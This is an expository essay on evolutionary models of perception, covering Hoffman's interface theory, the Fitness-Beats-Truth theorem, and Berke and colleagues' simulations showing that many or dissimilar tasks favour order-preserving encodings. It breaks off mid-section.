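# Whether variable environments and flexible goals select for veridical perception

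## The question and the single-task result behind it

Perception is usually called veridical when it presents the world as it is. Most vision scientists think that human perception is largely veridical, and that it evolved this way because animals that see more accurately act more successfully and leave more offspring. Since the late 2000s, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and several co-workers have argued the opposite. In most of their evolutionary models, a perceptual system tuned to usefulness drives out one tuned to the facts. But those models nearly always score perception on a single task. Real animals use the same eyes to find food and to spot predators, and a system that serves many purposes may have to keep track of the world. Psychologists and philosophers have since used simulations and mathematics to study whether it must, and how much of the world it would have to track.

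### A frog and its pools

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, introduce the problem with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs fail if the water is too salty, and they also fail if it is not salty enough. Let salinity run from 0 to 100, with the best value at 50. Each level of salinity is a world state, that is, one of the ways the relevant part of the world can be. The frog has no access to the level itself. It has a percept, the inner state that a pool produces in it, and we can suppose that it has only four of these, labelled red, yellow, green and blue. (The labels are arbitrary. The water need not look coloured.)

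An encoding is the fixed mapping from world states to percepts. If two salinities produce the same percept, the encoding merges them, and the frog cannot tell them apart afterwards. A separate step, the readout, maps percepts to actions such as laying eggs or hopping on. The readout can change with the animal's current goal while the encoding stays the same.

In *Computational evolutionary perception* (Hoffman and Singh, 2012), the payoff depends on the state of the world, the organism, the organism's condition and the kind of action. A steak is worth a good deal to a hungry tiger that wants to eat, nothing to a sated tiger that wants to mate, and nothing to a cow in any condition. Once the organism, its condition and the action are fixed, a payoff function gives each world state a number, which is its value for that one purpose. "Task" and "goal" are other names for a payoff function. The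 frog's payoff function for egg-laying is a bell curve over salinity that peaks at 50.

One way to assign the four percepts is to divide the scale into consecutive ranges: 0 to 25 gives red, 25 to 50 yellow, 50 to 75 green and 75 to 100 blue. This encoding is order-preserving, meaning that each percept covers an unbroken stretch of a world dimension. Every yellow pool is therefore saltier than every red one. Another way is to assign percepts by payoff. Salinities near 50 give blue, those a little further away on either side give green, and so on out to red at both ends, so a pool at 30 and a pool at 70 look alike. This is an interface strategy, an encoding that groups world states by their payoff on a given task, regardless of their order in the world.

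Order-preserving percepts serve the frog badly for laying eggs. *The interface theory of perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) pointed out that under a symmetrical curve of this kind, the two middle percepts have the same expected payoff, as do the two outer ones, so four percepts yield only two grades of useful information. Hoffman and Singh had earlier constructed a harsher case, with payoff peaks at 25 and 75 and troughs at 0, 50 and 100. Each quarter of the scale then contains exactly one slope of the curve, so all four percepts have the same expected payoff, and an animal offered quantities of 48 and 71 can only guess, although 71 is far better. An animal with an interface encoding can tell those two apart, but its percepts are useless for estimating the quantity, because its best estimate is 50 whichever percept it has.

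"Veridical" can mean several things in this setting, and a result about one need not hold for another. In the simulations it usually means order-preserving. It could also mean injective, which requires every world state to have its own percept. The percepts need not resemble the states or follow any order, so a code that assigns a different random label to each salinity is injective. Ecological veridicality is weaker than injectivity. It only requires an encoding to separate world states that have different payoffs in the animal's tasks. Suppose egg-laying is the frog's only task and it has plenty of percepts. An encoding that merges salinities 30 and 70, which have equal payoffs, but separates every pair with unequal payoffs is then ecologically veridical, though it is neither injective nor order-preserving.

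Hoffman and colleagues built a general account, the interface theory of perception, on cases like the frog's. They compare percepts to the icons on a computer desktop. A blue, rectangular icon may stand for a text file that is neither blue nor rectangular, and it is useful partly because it hides the circuitry. They argue that space and time are our desktop and physical objects are the icons. They also cite animals whose shortcuts misfire. Dragonflies find water by its horizontally polarised reflections and sometimes lay their eggs on oil slicks or shiny tombstones. Male jewel beetles have swarmed over discarded beer bottles that were as brown, glossy and dimpled as a female's wing-casings. These cases make it plausible that selection can leave a species with a crude test for something useful, but they don't settle what human vision is like. Hoffman and colleagues rely on models for the general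 claim.

### Encodings in competition

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, had perceptual strategies compete in a foraging game. Two agents, drawn at random from an infinite population, take turns choosing one of three territories, so the second chooses from the remaining two. In the basic version, each territory holds between 1 and 100 units of one resource. The payoff counts as reproductive success, so a strategy's share of the population grows when its average payoff is higher than the population's. The share changes according to the replicator equation, ẋᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − φ), where xᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes, fᵢ is the strategy's average payoff and φ is the average payoff over the whole population.

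In the first games the payoff rose with the quantity. One agent saw exact quantities. Its rival saw only whether a quantity lay above some boundary, but it chose first because seeing less takes less time, and it had less deducted from its payoff for information. The best boundary for this coarse agent is 100/√3, or about 58, and Mark and colleagues' formula then gives it an expected payoff of roughly 70. A random choice would yield 50.5, and an agent that saw exact quantities and chose first would get about 75. One bit of information per territory therefore provides most of the possible gain over random choice, and when each bit reduces the payoff, the coarse agent wins over a wide range of conditions. This result concerns how much detail is worth perceiving. It is not an argument against veridicality in the sense of preserving order, because the coarse agent's encoding also preserves order.

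The more telling contest used a bell-shaped payoff with its peak at 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The first strategy had a separate percept for each of the hundred quantities, an injective encoding. The other two had three percepts each. One preserved order and used the best available boundaries, while the other was an interface encoding that ran red, yellow, green, yellow, red along the scale. Because both had three percepts, Mark and colleagues deducted the same amount from their payoffs for information, so any difference between them came from how they grouped the quantities. With no deduction for information, the average payoffs were as follows.

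| Payoff to | against order-preserving | against interface | against full detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving, 3 percepts | 60.15 | 59.05 | 58.11 |
| Interface, 3 percepts | 63.19 | 61.77 | 60.83 |
| Full detail, 100 percepts | 65.72 | 64.46 | 63.43 |

The interface encoding earned about 5 per cent more than the order-preserving one against every opponent. In these contests, the order-preserving encoding died out whenever the starting population contained any interface agents. This is the evidence for the claim that interface strategies beat veridical ones of equal complexity. The comparison is fair because the two encodings had the same number of percepts and neither had a badly placed boundary.

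The full-detail agent, by contrast, earned the most when information had no cost, and it kept winning until its costs reached a little over 4 per cent of its expected payoff, when the interface encoding overtook it. In more complex environments, the interface encoding won at lower costs. With thirty territories, it eliminated both rivals once those costs passed 2.8 per cent, and with thirty resources in each of three territories, 0.5 per cent was enough.

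Hoffman and colleagues later summed up this work by writing that realist strategies have a chance only when payoff varies monotonically with quantity, meaning that it only rises or only falls as quantity increases. The 2010 results are less sweeping, since an agent that saw everything survived a bell-shaped payoff as long as the penalty for seeing was small. Mark and colleagues claimed only that selection *can* drive true perceptions to extinction. They also listed features their games left out, including changes in the statistics of the environment and agents that change their perceptual strategy during their lives.

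A tournament ranks only the strategies entered in it, so Hoffman and colleagues also used genetic algorithms, which start from random agents and breed the successful ones, with mutation, over many generations. In one version, simulated robots gather cans from a grid whose squares each hold up to ten. The payoff again has a single peak, at five cans, and falls to zero for an empty or full square. Interface encodings dominated the final populations, according to Berke and colleagues' account of this work.

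The best-known argument for the interface theory is a theorem. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies for choosing among percepts, both using the same perceptual encoding. The "Truth" strategy finds the single world state most likely to have caused each available percept and chooses by the payoff of that state. The "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could have caused the percept, weighted by their probability. According to the theorem in their 2017 manuscript, over all possible payoff functions and all prior probability distributions on world states, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of percepts. That is one third for four percepts and 98 per cent for 101. In their worked example with three foods and two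 percepts, Truth gets an expected payoff of 5 when 6.6 is available, because the rare food worth 20 is never the most likely cause of either percept. Part of the proof is hard to dispute, since an agent that picks the highest expected payoff cannot on average make a worse first choice than an agent that uses another rule. The numerical bound is less secure, because it comes from counting how often both strategies would rank the same percept first, and the count treats all pairings of first choices as equally likely. Prakash and colleagues add that the result also holds for payoff functions that change over time, because both strategies face the same function at any moment, but this assumes that the animal knows its current payoff function. The published version (2021) makes the result conditional on the assumption that perception infers states of the objective world. Because both strategies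 use the same encoding, the theorem bears on how an animal should use its percepts but leaves open which percepts it should have.

### Payoffs that rise steadily

An interface encoding has an advantage over an order-preserving one when payoff does not follow the order of the world. Suppose instead that the frog's eggs did better the saltier the water. If the encoding gives salinities of 20 and 40 the same percept because their payoffs are close, it should give 30 that percept too, since its payoff lies between theirs. Each percept then covers an unbroken stretch of the scale, so the interface strategy also preserves order. The same is true if payoff falls steadily as salinity rises. Payoff still determines where the boundaries between percepts go. In Mark and colleagues' games with a rising payoff, the best boundaries were closer together at high quantities, where finer distinctions were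 worth most, although evenly spaced boundaries would have given better estimates of the quantity.

Hoffman and colleagues have two reasons for treating such payoffs as exceptional. The first is that five world states with five different payoffs can be ranked in 120 ways, and payoffs rise steadily in only one of these and fall steadily in only one other. The proportion shrinks with every state added, and later theorems extend this kind of count from order to other structures. But counting possible functions gives only weak evidence about which ones animals actually encounter. The second, better reason is that bodies have to keep many quantities within limits. Too little water kills and so does too much, and the same is true of salt. Payoffs that peak at an intermediate amount should therefore be common, though not universal, since more distance from a snake is presumably always better for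 a frog.

### Marr's hint and an open question

The argument that flexible goals favor veridical perception is older than the models it is used to answer. David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) shaped the computational study of sight, held that human vision delivers "a true description of what is there", but he did not believe this of every animal. In his account, a housefly relies on a few triggers, one of which makes it land when the visual field expands fast enough, and it has no conception of a surface. A frog detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size, which in its surroundings are mostly flies. Such systems are quick, use few resources, and work well enough, even if the fly sometimes wastes energy on a falling leaf.

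Marr said little about why evolution would favour more detailed perception. Hoffman and Singh quote his closest approach to an answer, "The payoff is more flexibility; the price, the complexity of the analysis", to which he added the time and the size of brain that the analysis requires. They call this a hint and expand on it. An animal with a large repertoire of behaviour can act well in many situations, but only if its visual descriptions can guide the right choice in each of them. If that is correct, the benefits of detail might outweigh the penalty that ruined the full-detail agent in Mark and colleagues' games, where the agent had only one use for the detail.

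Hoffman and Singh restated the suggestion in their own terms. They wrote that as organisms become more complex, they acquire more kinds of action, each with its own payoff function. Evolution could supply, and sometimes does supply, a separate set of percepts for each kind, but eventually there would be too many to maintain. Alternatively, one set of percepts could serve several kinds of action, at some loss to each. They expected a mixture, in which a few encodings each serve a cluster of actions with similar payoffs. A single encoding that has to accommodate more and more payoff functions f₁, f₂, …, f_k becomes less tied to any one of them. They asked whether it also comes to carry more information about the world itself.

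Hoffman and Singh suspected that it typically would not. A shared encoding would be a best fit to its payoff functions, much as a regression line passes as close as possible to a scatter of points, and they saw "no principled reason" why the best fit should also be the truest. Their argument rests mostly on this analogy, which is loose because a model would have to show whether a shared encoding behaves like an average of the payoffs it serves. They said that the question must stay open until detailed models had been developed and studied. Ten years later Berke and colleagues, who built their own simulations with many tasks, reported that later work on the interface theory had not supplied such models, and that they knew of only two earlier papers in the large literature of commentary that had considered the matter.

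## Why a percept tuned to one payoff fails when goals change

Berke and colleagues begin by having the frog need food as well as a place to lay its eggs. The most nutritious fly larvae tend to live in fresh water. Under the interface encoding for egg-laying, pools at salinity 5 and 95 both look red, because both are bad for the eggs. A hungry frog needs the pool at 5 but cannot tell it from the one at 95. An encoding tuned to feeding can pick out the freshest pools and merge all the others, but then the frog eats well and cannot find a pool near 50 to lay its eggs in.

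The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

1. An animal has several goals, and the payoffs for one goal cannot be worked out from the payoffs for another.
2. A single encoding supplies the percepts for all of these goals, and it stays the same when the goal changes.
3. The readout can change. The animal knows what it currently wants and can act differently on the same percept.
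4. Reproductive success depends on the payoffs from all the goals together.
5. So an encoding that merges two world states costs the animal something whenever it has to choose between them for a goal on which their payoffs differ. Selection will favour keeping such states apart, unless the additional percepts cost more than they earn.

As the number of goals grows, fewer pairs of states have equal payoffs for every goal, so fewer pairs can share a percept without loss. Berke and colleagues expect the distinction between interface and veridical perception to disappear eventually. But the argument from added goals by itself supports only ecological veridicality, and gives no reason to expect percepts to follow the order of the world. It also assumes that the encoding stays fixed, since an animal whose perception changed with its goals could have a different interface for each.

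### Four pools

A small example shows how much each premise matters. Suppose there are four equally likely pools, with salinities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Eggs do well at salinities 2 and 3, and food is plentiful at 1 and 2.

| Salinity | Payoff for eggs | Payoff for food | Percept tuned to eggs | Percept tuned to food | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | bad | good | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | good | good | 10 |
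| 3 | 10 | 0 | good | bad | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | bad | bad | 0 |

Each task alone needs only two percepts, but the pair that works perfectly for one task is useless for the other. If a hungry frog has the egg-laying percepts, "good" means pool 2 or pool 3, one worth 10 and the other nothing, so the expected payoff is 5. "Bad" means pool 1 or pool 4, and the expected payoff is also 5. Because the expected payoffs are equal, no readout of these percepts can help the frog. The same is true for a frog that tries to lay eggs using the feeding percepts.

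Berke and colleagues argue that what matters to an animal is a thing's value when the animal has to act, not its average value across all situations. This answers a possible defense of the interface theory, that perception could still track one payoff function, the average over all the animal's goals. In the example, the average payoffs are 5, 10, 5 and 0, so an encoding tuned to them has three percepts and merges pools 1 and 3. But pool 1 is worth 0 for eggs and 10 for food, and pool 3 is the reverse, so a frog choosing between them has to guess, whichever goal it has.

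Suppose the frog chooses between two different pools drawn at random, and is looking for food half the time and for a place to lay eggs the other half. With all four percepts it earns 8.33 on average, and with either of the two-percept interfaces it earns 6.67. With the three-percept encoding tuned to average payoff it earns 7.5, which is better than two percepts but worse than the 7.92 it earns with three percepts that merge pools 3 and 4 instead. Merging pools 3 and 4 loses less because they differ only for egg-laying. Pools 1 and 3 differ for both tasks, but in opposite directions, so averaging the payoffs hides this conflict between goals, even though the frog needs to tell the two pools apart for either task.

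The general reason is that the animal makes its choice after it knows its goal. Suppose goal g occurs with probability p_g, and option i produces percept xᵢ. An animal that can adjust its choice to its goal expects to earn

Σ_g p_g · maxᵢ E[f_g | xᵢ],

because it takes the best option for each goal separately. An animal that has to make one choice for all its goals can earn no more than

maxᵢ Σ_g p_g · E[f_g | xᵢ].

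An animal that picks the best option for its current goal does at least as well on average as one that always picks the option with the highest average payoff, and it does better whenever different goals call for different options. Tracking the average payoff would be right for an animal that did not know its current goal or could not act on that knowledge. The argument from changing goals assumes that the animal knows its goal and can adjust its choices accordingly.

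Suppose the frog had both interfaces at once. Pool 1 would be bad for eggs and good for food, pool 2 good for both, pool 3 good for eggs and bad for food, and pool 4 bad for both. Each pool has a different combination, so the combined encoding is injective, even though it contains only information about payoffs. If there were a fifth pool too salty for either purpose, it would look the same as pool 4 and the encoding would no longer be injective, but the frog would lose nothing by confusing the two.

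Gary Lupyan, a psychologist, objected that organisms face many tasks and need flexible representations to deal with them. In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash agreed that the need to deal with many tasks makes perception sensitive to many dimensions, but they denied that this amounts to tracking the truth. In their view, our perceptions are broadly useful because they are adequately tuned to many fitness functions. Both descriptions fit the encoding of the four pools, because it is tuned to two payoff functions and also tells every pool apart, and nothing in the frog's behaviour could favour one description over the other.

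They also returned to the idea of a few representations, each shared by similar payoff functions. Whether this escapes the argument depends on how the frog uses them. If the frog always has both interfaces available, together they separate all four pools. If it has only one available at a time, its percepts change with its goal, which the argument rules out by assumption.

In a third arrangement, each representation is always present but connected to only one kind of behaviour. Real frogs seem to be built this way. Papineau (2004) points out in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* that a frog uses different visual information to catch prey, to steer around obstacles and to jump away from looming threats. Damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities and spare the others. The frog as a whole may then register all the relevant differences, but it has no shared percept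 that registers them together. The argument assumes a single encoding, so it doesn't apply to such an animal.

Singh and Prakash report that if a payoff depends on several features of the world in a non-monotonic way, the best percepts usually mix the features so thoroughly that none can be recovered. That is plausible for a single payoff function, but a second goal can undo the mixing, provided that it depends on the same features in a different way. For example, if an animal learns the sum of two quantities from one payoff and their difference from another, it can work out both quantities, which it could not do from either payoff alone.

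### Too much and too little

In 2015, the vision scientist Barton Anderson made a related argument that applies even when an animal has only one goal. Berke and colleagues mention it among the criticisms of the interface theory, describing it as the charge that Hoffman had neglected adaptation within an animal's lifetime. Anderson accepted that payoffs often peak at an intermediate amount, but thought Hoffman had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. If an animal perceives salt only by its payoff, far too little and far too much produce the same percept, so the animal can tell that something is wrong but not whether it needs more salt or less.

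Suppose an animal's salt level is equally likely to be low, right or high. Eating salt raises the level by one step, drinking lowers it by one step, and resting leaves it unchanged. The animal gets a payoff of 10 if it ends up at the right level and 0 otherwise. An interface encoding that groups the levels by their present value has two percepts, "good" for the right level and "bad" for the other two. When the animal perceives "good", it rests and gets 10. When it perceives "bad", it can't tell whether to eat salt or drink, and either choice is wrong half the time. Its average payoff over the three levels is therefore 6.67, whereas with a separate percept for each level it would always get 10.

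This is the argument from several goals in another form. Eating has payoffs of 10, 0 and 0 across the three levels, resting has 0, 10 and 0, and drinking has 0, 0 and 10. Hoffman and Singh's definition makes payoff depend on the kind of action, so the animal faces three payoff functions, which together distinguish all three levels. The interface looked sufficient only because it was tuned to how good each level is to be in, whereas the animal needs to know how good each action would be. Three arbitrary labels would serve this animal just as well as percepts that rise steadily with the quantity, so Anderson's argument doesn't establish his conclusion that percepts must rise this way.

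Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, replying to Anderson, saw no reason why perceptions learned within a lifetime should differ in kind from those produced by natural selection. They gave the example of megapodes, birds that live independently from the day they hatch and use innate perception to keep their bodies in balance. They are right that the time scale doesn't matter. Natural selection could give the salt-regulating animal a fixed rule to eat when low and drink when high, but the animal would still need different percepts for low and high to follow it. The megapode example shows that an animal can be born with adequate percepts, but not whether those percepts merge too little with too much.

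Their main answer was that an animal can regulate itself without knowing the state of the world. It only needs to find out which actions raise or lower its fitness, and do more of those that raise it. They compared the animal to a reinforcement learning agent (a machine learning system that learns from rewards) that observes only its rewards.

We can test this on a slightly larger case, in which the salt level runs from three steps too low to three steps too high and the percept depends only on the distance from the ideal. An animal that is two steps off eats some salt, without knowing whether its level is too low or too high. If the percept changes to "one step off", its level was low and it should keep eating. If the percept changes to "three steps off", its level was high and it should drink instead. Either way, the animal gets back to the ideal. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash are right that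 this kind of regulation is possible, and if Anderson meant that it is impossible, he was wrong.

This method is slower, however, because half the time the first step goes the wrong way. The animal then needs two more steps than it would have needed with a better percept, so on average it takes one extra step. Near a lethal limit, the first step would kill half of the animals. The method also needs percepts with several grades. If the animal could perceive only "good" and "bad", its percept would not change when it moved from two below the ideal to one below, so it would have no gradient to follow.

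After the animal takes a step, it can tell which side of the ideal it is on from what it did and how the percept changed. It thus recovers from memory the distinction that the encoding left out. But to know the effect of eating salt *before* it eats, the animal needs percepts that already differ between low and high salt levels, because the effect differs between them. So the reply answers the claim that regulation would be impossible, but not the claim that an animal does better if it can tell too much from too little, and that advantage is enough for selection to favor the ability.

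The reply is stronger when many variables are involved. The value of food depends on its sugars, salts, amino acids and vitamins, among other things, and no animal could track them all. An animal can still learn that eggs are good to eat and poison ivy is not, without knowing that vitamins exist. That seems correct, and it limits how much accurate perception the argument can support. The animal has to distinguish states that call for different actions, but it doesn't need to know the chemistry that makes them different.

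John Hummel, a cognitive psychologist, gave a case with the same structure in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*. Suppose the best quantity of a resource is 50 today and 75 tomorrow. An animal whose percepts follow quantity can learn to prefer a different percept, but an animal whose percepts are tuned to the old payoff cannot, because 75, now the ideal amount, looks the same to it as 25, which is far too little. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash answered that there is no a priori reason why interface strategies should adapt more slowly than veridical ones. But if the encoding is fixed, no amount of learning in the readout will separate 25 from 75, so their answer works only if the encoding can be retuned as fast as payoffs change.

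Hummel also complained that their models confuse perception with action. They replied that their genetic algorithms had separate genes for perception and action, that both evolved, and that veridical perception never appeared in a final generation. A separate readout was not enough to produce veridical perception, as the argument predicts, because those foragers had only one payoff function and a flexible readout had nothing to adjust to.

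### Agents driven by a single cue

The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) that Hoffman's result holds only for an unusually simple, cue-driven kind of agent. The idea of a cue-driven agent comes from Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), whose account of the evolution of belief David Spurrett summarises in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015). Sterelny begins with detection systems, which link one signal from the environment to one response. A cockroach, for example, has hair cells that register a gust of air, and it runs from the gust, which may come from a striking toad. Such systems need few resources, and they work well when the environment is informationally transparent, meaning that simple cues correspond reliably to what matters to the animal. In a translucent environment, the same cue may accompany a good opportunity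 or a bad one. Sterelny calls an environment hostile if other organisms cause the confusion, as when a predatory firefly imitates the flashes of a potential mate.

Animals can improve on a detection system in two ways. They can combine several cues to track one thing. Reed warblers, for example, decide whether to throw out an egg based on its size, colour, shape and timing, and on recent sightings of a cuckoo. Animals can also have several possible responses to the same thing. A vervet monkey that recognises an eagle may hide, prepare to fight or become more alert. Sterelny says an animal with both abilities has decoupled representations, which are inner states that track part of the world without being tied to any particular behaviour.

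Papineau objected that the monkey may have separate percepts for a nearby eagle and a distant one, each with its own fixed response, in which case nothing has been decoupled. He proposed a stricter test, by which a representation is decoupled if it leads to different responses when it combines with different *motivations*. An animal that recognises a fruit tree may shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. The argument from changing goals requires this combination of a fixed encoding and a flexible readout. Papineau thinks it may be fairly common. A rat would have it if it could learn to press a lever at the sound of a bell when hungry and to pull a chain at the same sound when thirsty, and he takes Sterelny's own account of rat experiments to imply that rats can learn this way.

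Sterelny also offers some support for the premise that animals know their current goal. He argues that selection should make internal signals of hunger or thirst clear and trustworthy, because the parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other. Spurrett replies that there are limits to how well a body can track its own states. An animal that misread its own needs would benefit less from a detailed percept, because it would sometimes apply the wrong readout.

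Martínez modelled what happens when one cue is not enough, starting with a version of Hoffman's set-up. A sender, which might be the visual part of a brain, observes a value between 0 and 1 for each of three resources and turns each value into one of four signals. A receiver then chooses the resource with the highest-ranked signal. With a bell-shaped payoff centred on 0.5, the best order-preserving encoding earned 0.48 and the best interface encoding earned 0.67. This gap is much wider than the 5 per cent that Mark and colleagues found, partly because Martínez's receiver always takes the highest signal. With an order-preserving encoding, it therefore chooses a value of 1, which is worth almost nothing, over a value near the peak.

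He then added a second source of information, inspired by the bark beetle, which chooses trees to breed and feed in by their odour and bark colour. In the model, the sender smells the concentration of a chemical, and the receiver separately sees whether the bark is dark or light, which are equally likely. The payoff peaks at a concentration of 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each case. An interface encoding tuned to the light-bark curve earned 0.40, and another that gave its top signal to both peaks earned 0.44. An order-preserving encoding earned the most, 0.66, with the receiver choosing the highest signal on light bark and the lowest on dark.

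The second source of information in this model is another sense rather than the state of the body, but formally that makes no difference. Hunger could replace light bark and the urge to lay eggs could replace dark bark without changing the calculation, because the receiver would still have information that the sender lacks. According to Martínez, the sender cannot calculate the payoff by itself, so it does best to report the concentration and leave the decision to the receiver. He calls the two pieces of information synergistic, meaning that together they reveal much more about payoff than either does alone. The four pools are an extreme case of this. A frog that doesn't know which goal it has gets only half the information it needs from the egg-laying percepts, and a hungry frog gets none.

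The figure of 50 per cent overstates the advantage of the encoding itself, though. The order-preserving encoding had a receiver that reversed its ranking of the signals with the colour of the bark, whereas, judging from Martínez's description and numbers, the interface encodings had a receiver that used the same ranking for both colours. The effects of encoding and receiver can be separated with an encoding that sorts concentrations by their distance from 0.8, with boundaries at distances of 0.07, 0.15 and 0.28. This encoding earns about 0.38 if the receiver keeps one ranking, close to Martínez's 0.40, and about 0.62 if the receiver can rank the signals afresh for dark bark. Most of the advantage in the model therefore comes from the flexible receiver, and the order-preserving encoding leads this particular rival by around 7 per cent when both have one.

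The interface does so well here because its payoff functions are not independent. Concentrations that are useless on light bark are mostly low, and low concentrations are the good ones on dark bark, so a percept that means "worthless on light bark" also predicts fairly well what is valuable on dark bark. With the four pools, the payoff for one goal gives no information about the payoff for the other, so a flexible readout does not help the interface at all. How strongly multiple goals select for veridical perception therefore depends on how the goals are related, as well as on how many there are.

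Martínez's robustness test, which varied the distance between the two peaks, supports this. The order-preserving encoding did best once the peaks were more than about one standard deviation apart. When the curves mostly overlapped, bark colour hardly mattered and an interface encoding was best again. The model assumes the positions of the peaks, and the beetles that inspired it may not face such a conflict. Martínez describes them as accepting a tree only if it has the right odour and dark bark. A beetle that rejects every light-barked tree has no second use for the odour, so bark colour gives it no reason to perceive the odour's concentration more accurately.

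## Simulations with one task, several tasks and thousands

Berke and colleagues built the kind of model that Hoffman and Singh had asked for. They took a simulation like those that had supported the interface theory and gave its agents more than one task. In one experiment they varied the number of tasks from 1 to 2,000, and in the other they used two tasks and varied how similar the tasks were.

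They started from the genetic algorithm with foraging robots. Hoffman, Singh and Mark's *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?* (2013) used water instead of cans, again with the best payoff at 5 units. The robots could see each of the eleven quantities from 0 to 10 only as red or green. After 500 generations, they saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 units in one colour and 2 to 8 units in the other.

### A generation, step by step

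Berke and colleagues' world also has eleven resources, numbered 1 to 11 in a fixed order, which could be the frog's pools ranked by salinity. An agent sees each resource as red or green, so there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible encodings. An encoding with six reds followed by five greens is order-preserving, but one with three reds, five greens and three more reds is not, because red covers both ends of the range.

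The payoff functions come from beta distributions, a family of curves defined between 0 and 1. Berke and colleagues cut each curve into eleven strips of equal width and used the area of each strip as the payoff of one resource, so each task's payoffs add up to 1. They specified each curve by its mode, which implies a single peak, and its concentration, which sets how narrow the peak is. The mode was equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. They replaced any function that only rose or only fell, since an interface tuned to such a payoff preserves order anyway.

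A run starts with a fixed set of payoff functions and 1,000 agents, each with a random row of letters. Each generation then goes as follows.

1. All agents face the same 100 rounds. Each round uses one payoff function, drawn at random from the set, and every agent knows which one it is.
2. Each round offers between 2 and 11 different resources, with every number of options equally likely.
3. An agent works out the average payoff, under the current function, of all the resources it sees as red and of all those it sees as green. It then takes a resource of the better colour.
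4. An agent's fitness is the sum of its payoffs over the 100 rounds. The next generation has 1,000 members, and an agent's chance of being the parent of any one of them is proportional to its fitness.
5. Each offspring copies its parent's row, except that each letter has a 0.001 probability of switching to the other colour. There is no mixing of two parents' rows.

At that rate, about one offspring in ninety carries a mutation. Berke and colleagues keep each agent's encoding the same for life, whatever the task, to represent the assumption that goals don't change perception. The third step is the flexible readout. These agents calculate the best response to their percepts from the first generation onwards, whereas the robots in the 2013 simulation had to evolve their responses. This makes the encoding's contribution easy to see, but it also gives the agents an advantage over real animals,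 which would have to learn or inherit a suitable response for every task.

### From one task to 2,000

In the first experiment, Berke and colleagues tested nine set sizes between 1 and 2,000 tasks, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each size. They then checked whether the most common encoding in the final population was order-preserving.

| Number of tasks | Runs in which an order-preserving encoding dominated |
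|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one task, an interface encoding won 92 per cent of the time, so the simulation reproduces the result it was meant to challenge. In most of the other 8 per cent, the winning encoding was veridical by accident. When a payoff function peaks near one end of the range, the most valuable resources may all lie at that end, and an encoding that separates them from the rest preserves order even though it wasn't selected for doing so. The splits were lopsided, as this explanation predicts. In half of these runs the dominant encoding gave one colour to two resources and the other to nine, and in the rest the split was three to eight or four to seven. If such cases don't count as veridical, Berke and colleagues say, the share of veridical encodings falls to about zero.

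Five tasks raised the share only to 12 per cent. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the difference is probably not due to chance, but interface encodings still dominated in 88 per cent of runs. So in this model, a handful of randomly chosen goals is not enough to make veridical perception the usual outcome.

With 2,000 tasks, the encodings differed in kind from the accidental ones. Out of a million final agents, 82 per cent split the range as evenly as eleven resources allow, with five in one colour and six in the other. Another 2 per cent had some other order-preserving encoding. In 11 per cent, the encoding differed from an even split by a single letter at one end, such as six greens, four reds and one green. The remaining 5 per cent had assorted interfaces.

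The 11 per cent are probably mutants, which would explain why 97 per cent of runs but only 84 per cent of agents count as veridical. If so, we can use their frequency to estimate how strongly selection acts against them. A harmful mutant's frequency, relative to the type it comes from, settles at roughly the mutation rate divided by the proportion of fitness it loses. Each even split has two end letters, which mutate at a combined rate of 0.002, and the mutants are about 13 per cent as common as the even splits. Seeing one end of the range in the wrong colour would then reduce an agent's fitness by only 1 or 2 per cent. Such a small loss is plausible because discarding functions that only rise or fall removes most of the tasks on which the end resources are the best.

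Each agent lived for 100 rounds, so it met at most 100 of the 2,000 tasks. A run of 1,500 generations has 150,000 rounds, so each task comes up about 75 times. The condition shows that selection favours an even split in a *lineage* that meets many tasks over time.

### Two tasks, alike or different

The second experiment used pairs of tasks. Berke and colleagues measured how similar the two tasks were by the overlap of their payoff functions, which is the area that lies under both curves. The overlap is 1 if the functions are identical and 0 if no resource has any value for both tasks. They divided the range from 0.10 to 1 into 90 bands and ran 100 simulations of 500 generations for each band.

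When the two functions were almost identical, with an overlap above 0.99, an order-preserving encoding dominated about 10 per cent of the runs, much as it did with a single task. At an overlap of about 0.50 it dominated 91 per cent, and at about 0.10 it dominated all of them. Two sufficiently different tasks can therefore make an order-preserving encoding dominate, which five random tasks could not do and 200 did only some of the time. This agrees with Martínez's robustness test, in which the distance between the two payoff peaks determined which encoding won.

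A small example shows how two tasks can have this effect when neither would alone. Suppose one task gives 5 points for resource 4 and one point less for each step away, down to zero, and the other does the same around resource 8. An agent with only the first task would do best to see resources 3, 4 and 5 in one colour and all the others in another, which is an interface. But if it faces each task half the time, under the simulation's rules for what it is offered, that encoding averages 3.29 points per round. An encoding that separates 1 to 5 from 6 to 11 averages 3.45, and none of the 2,048 encodings does better. With this encoding, the agent picks the lower group for the first task and the upper group for the second.

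### Why it can take hundreds of tasks

Berke and colleagues point out that they didn't choose the tasks in the first experiment to be distinct, so many of them were similar. That must be part of the reason hundreds of randomly chosen tasks were needed. The design of the experiments suggests two more factors, though neither experiment tested them separately.

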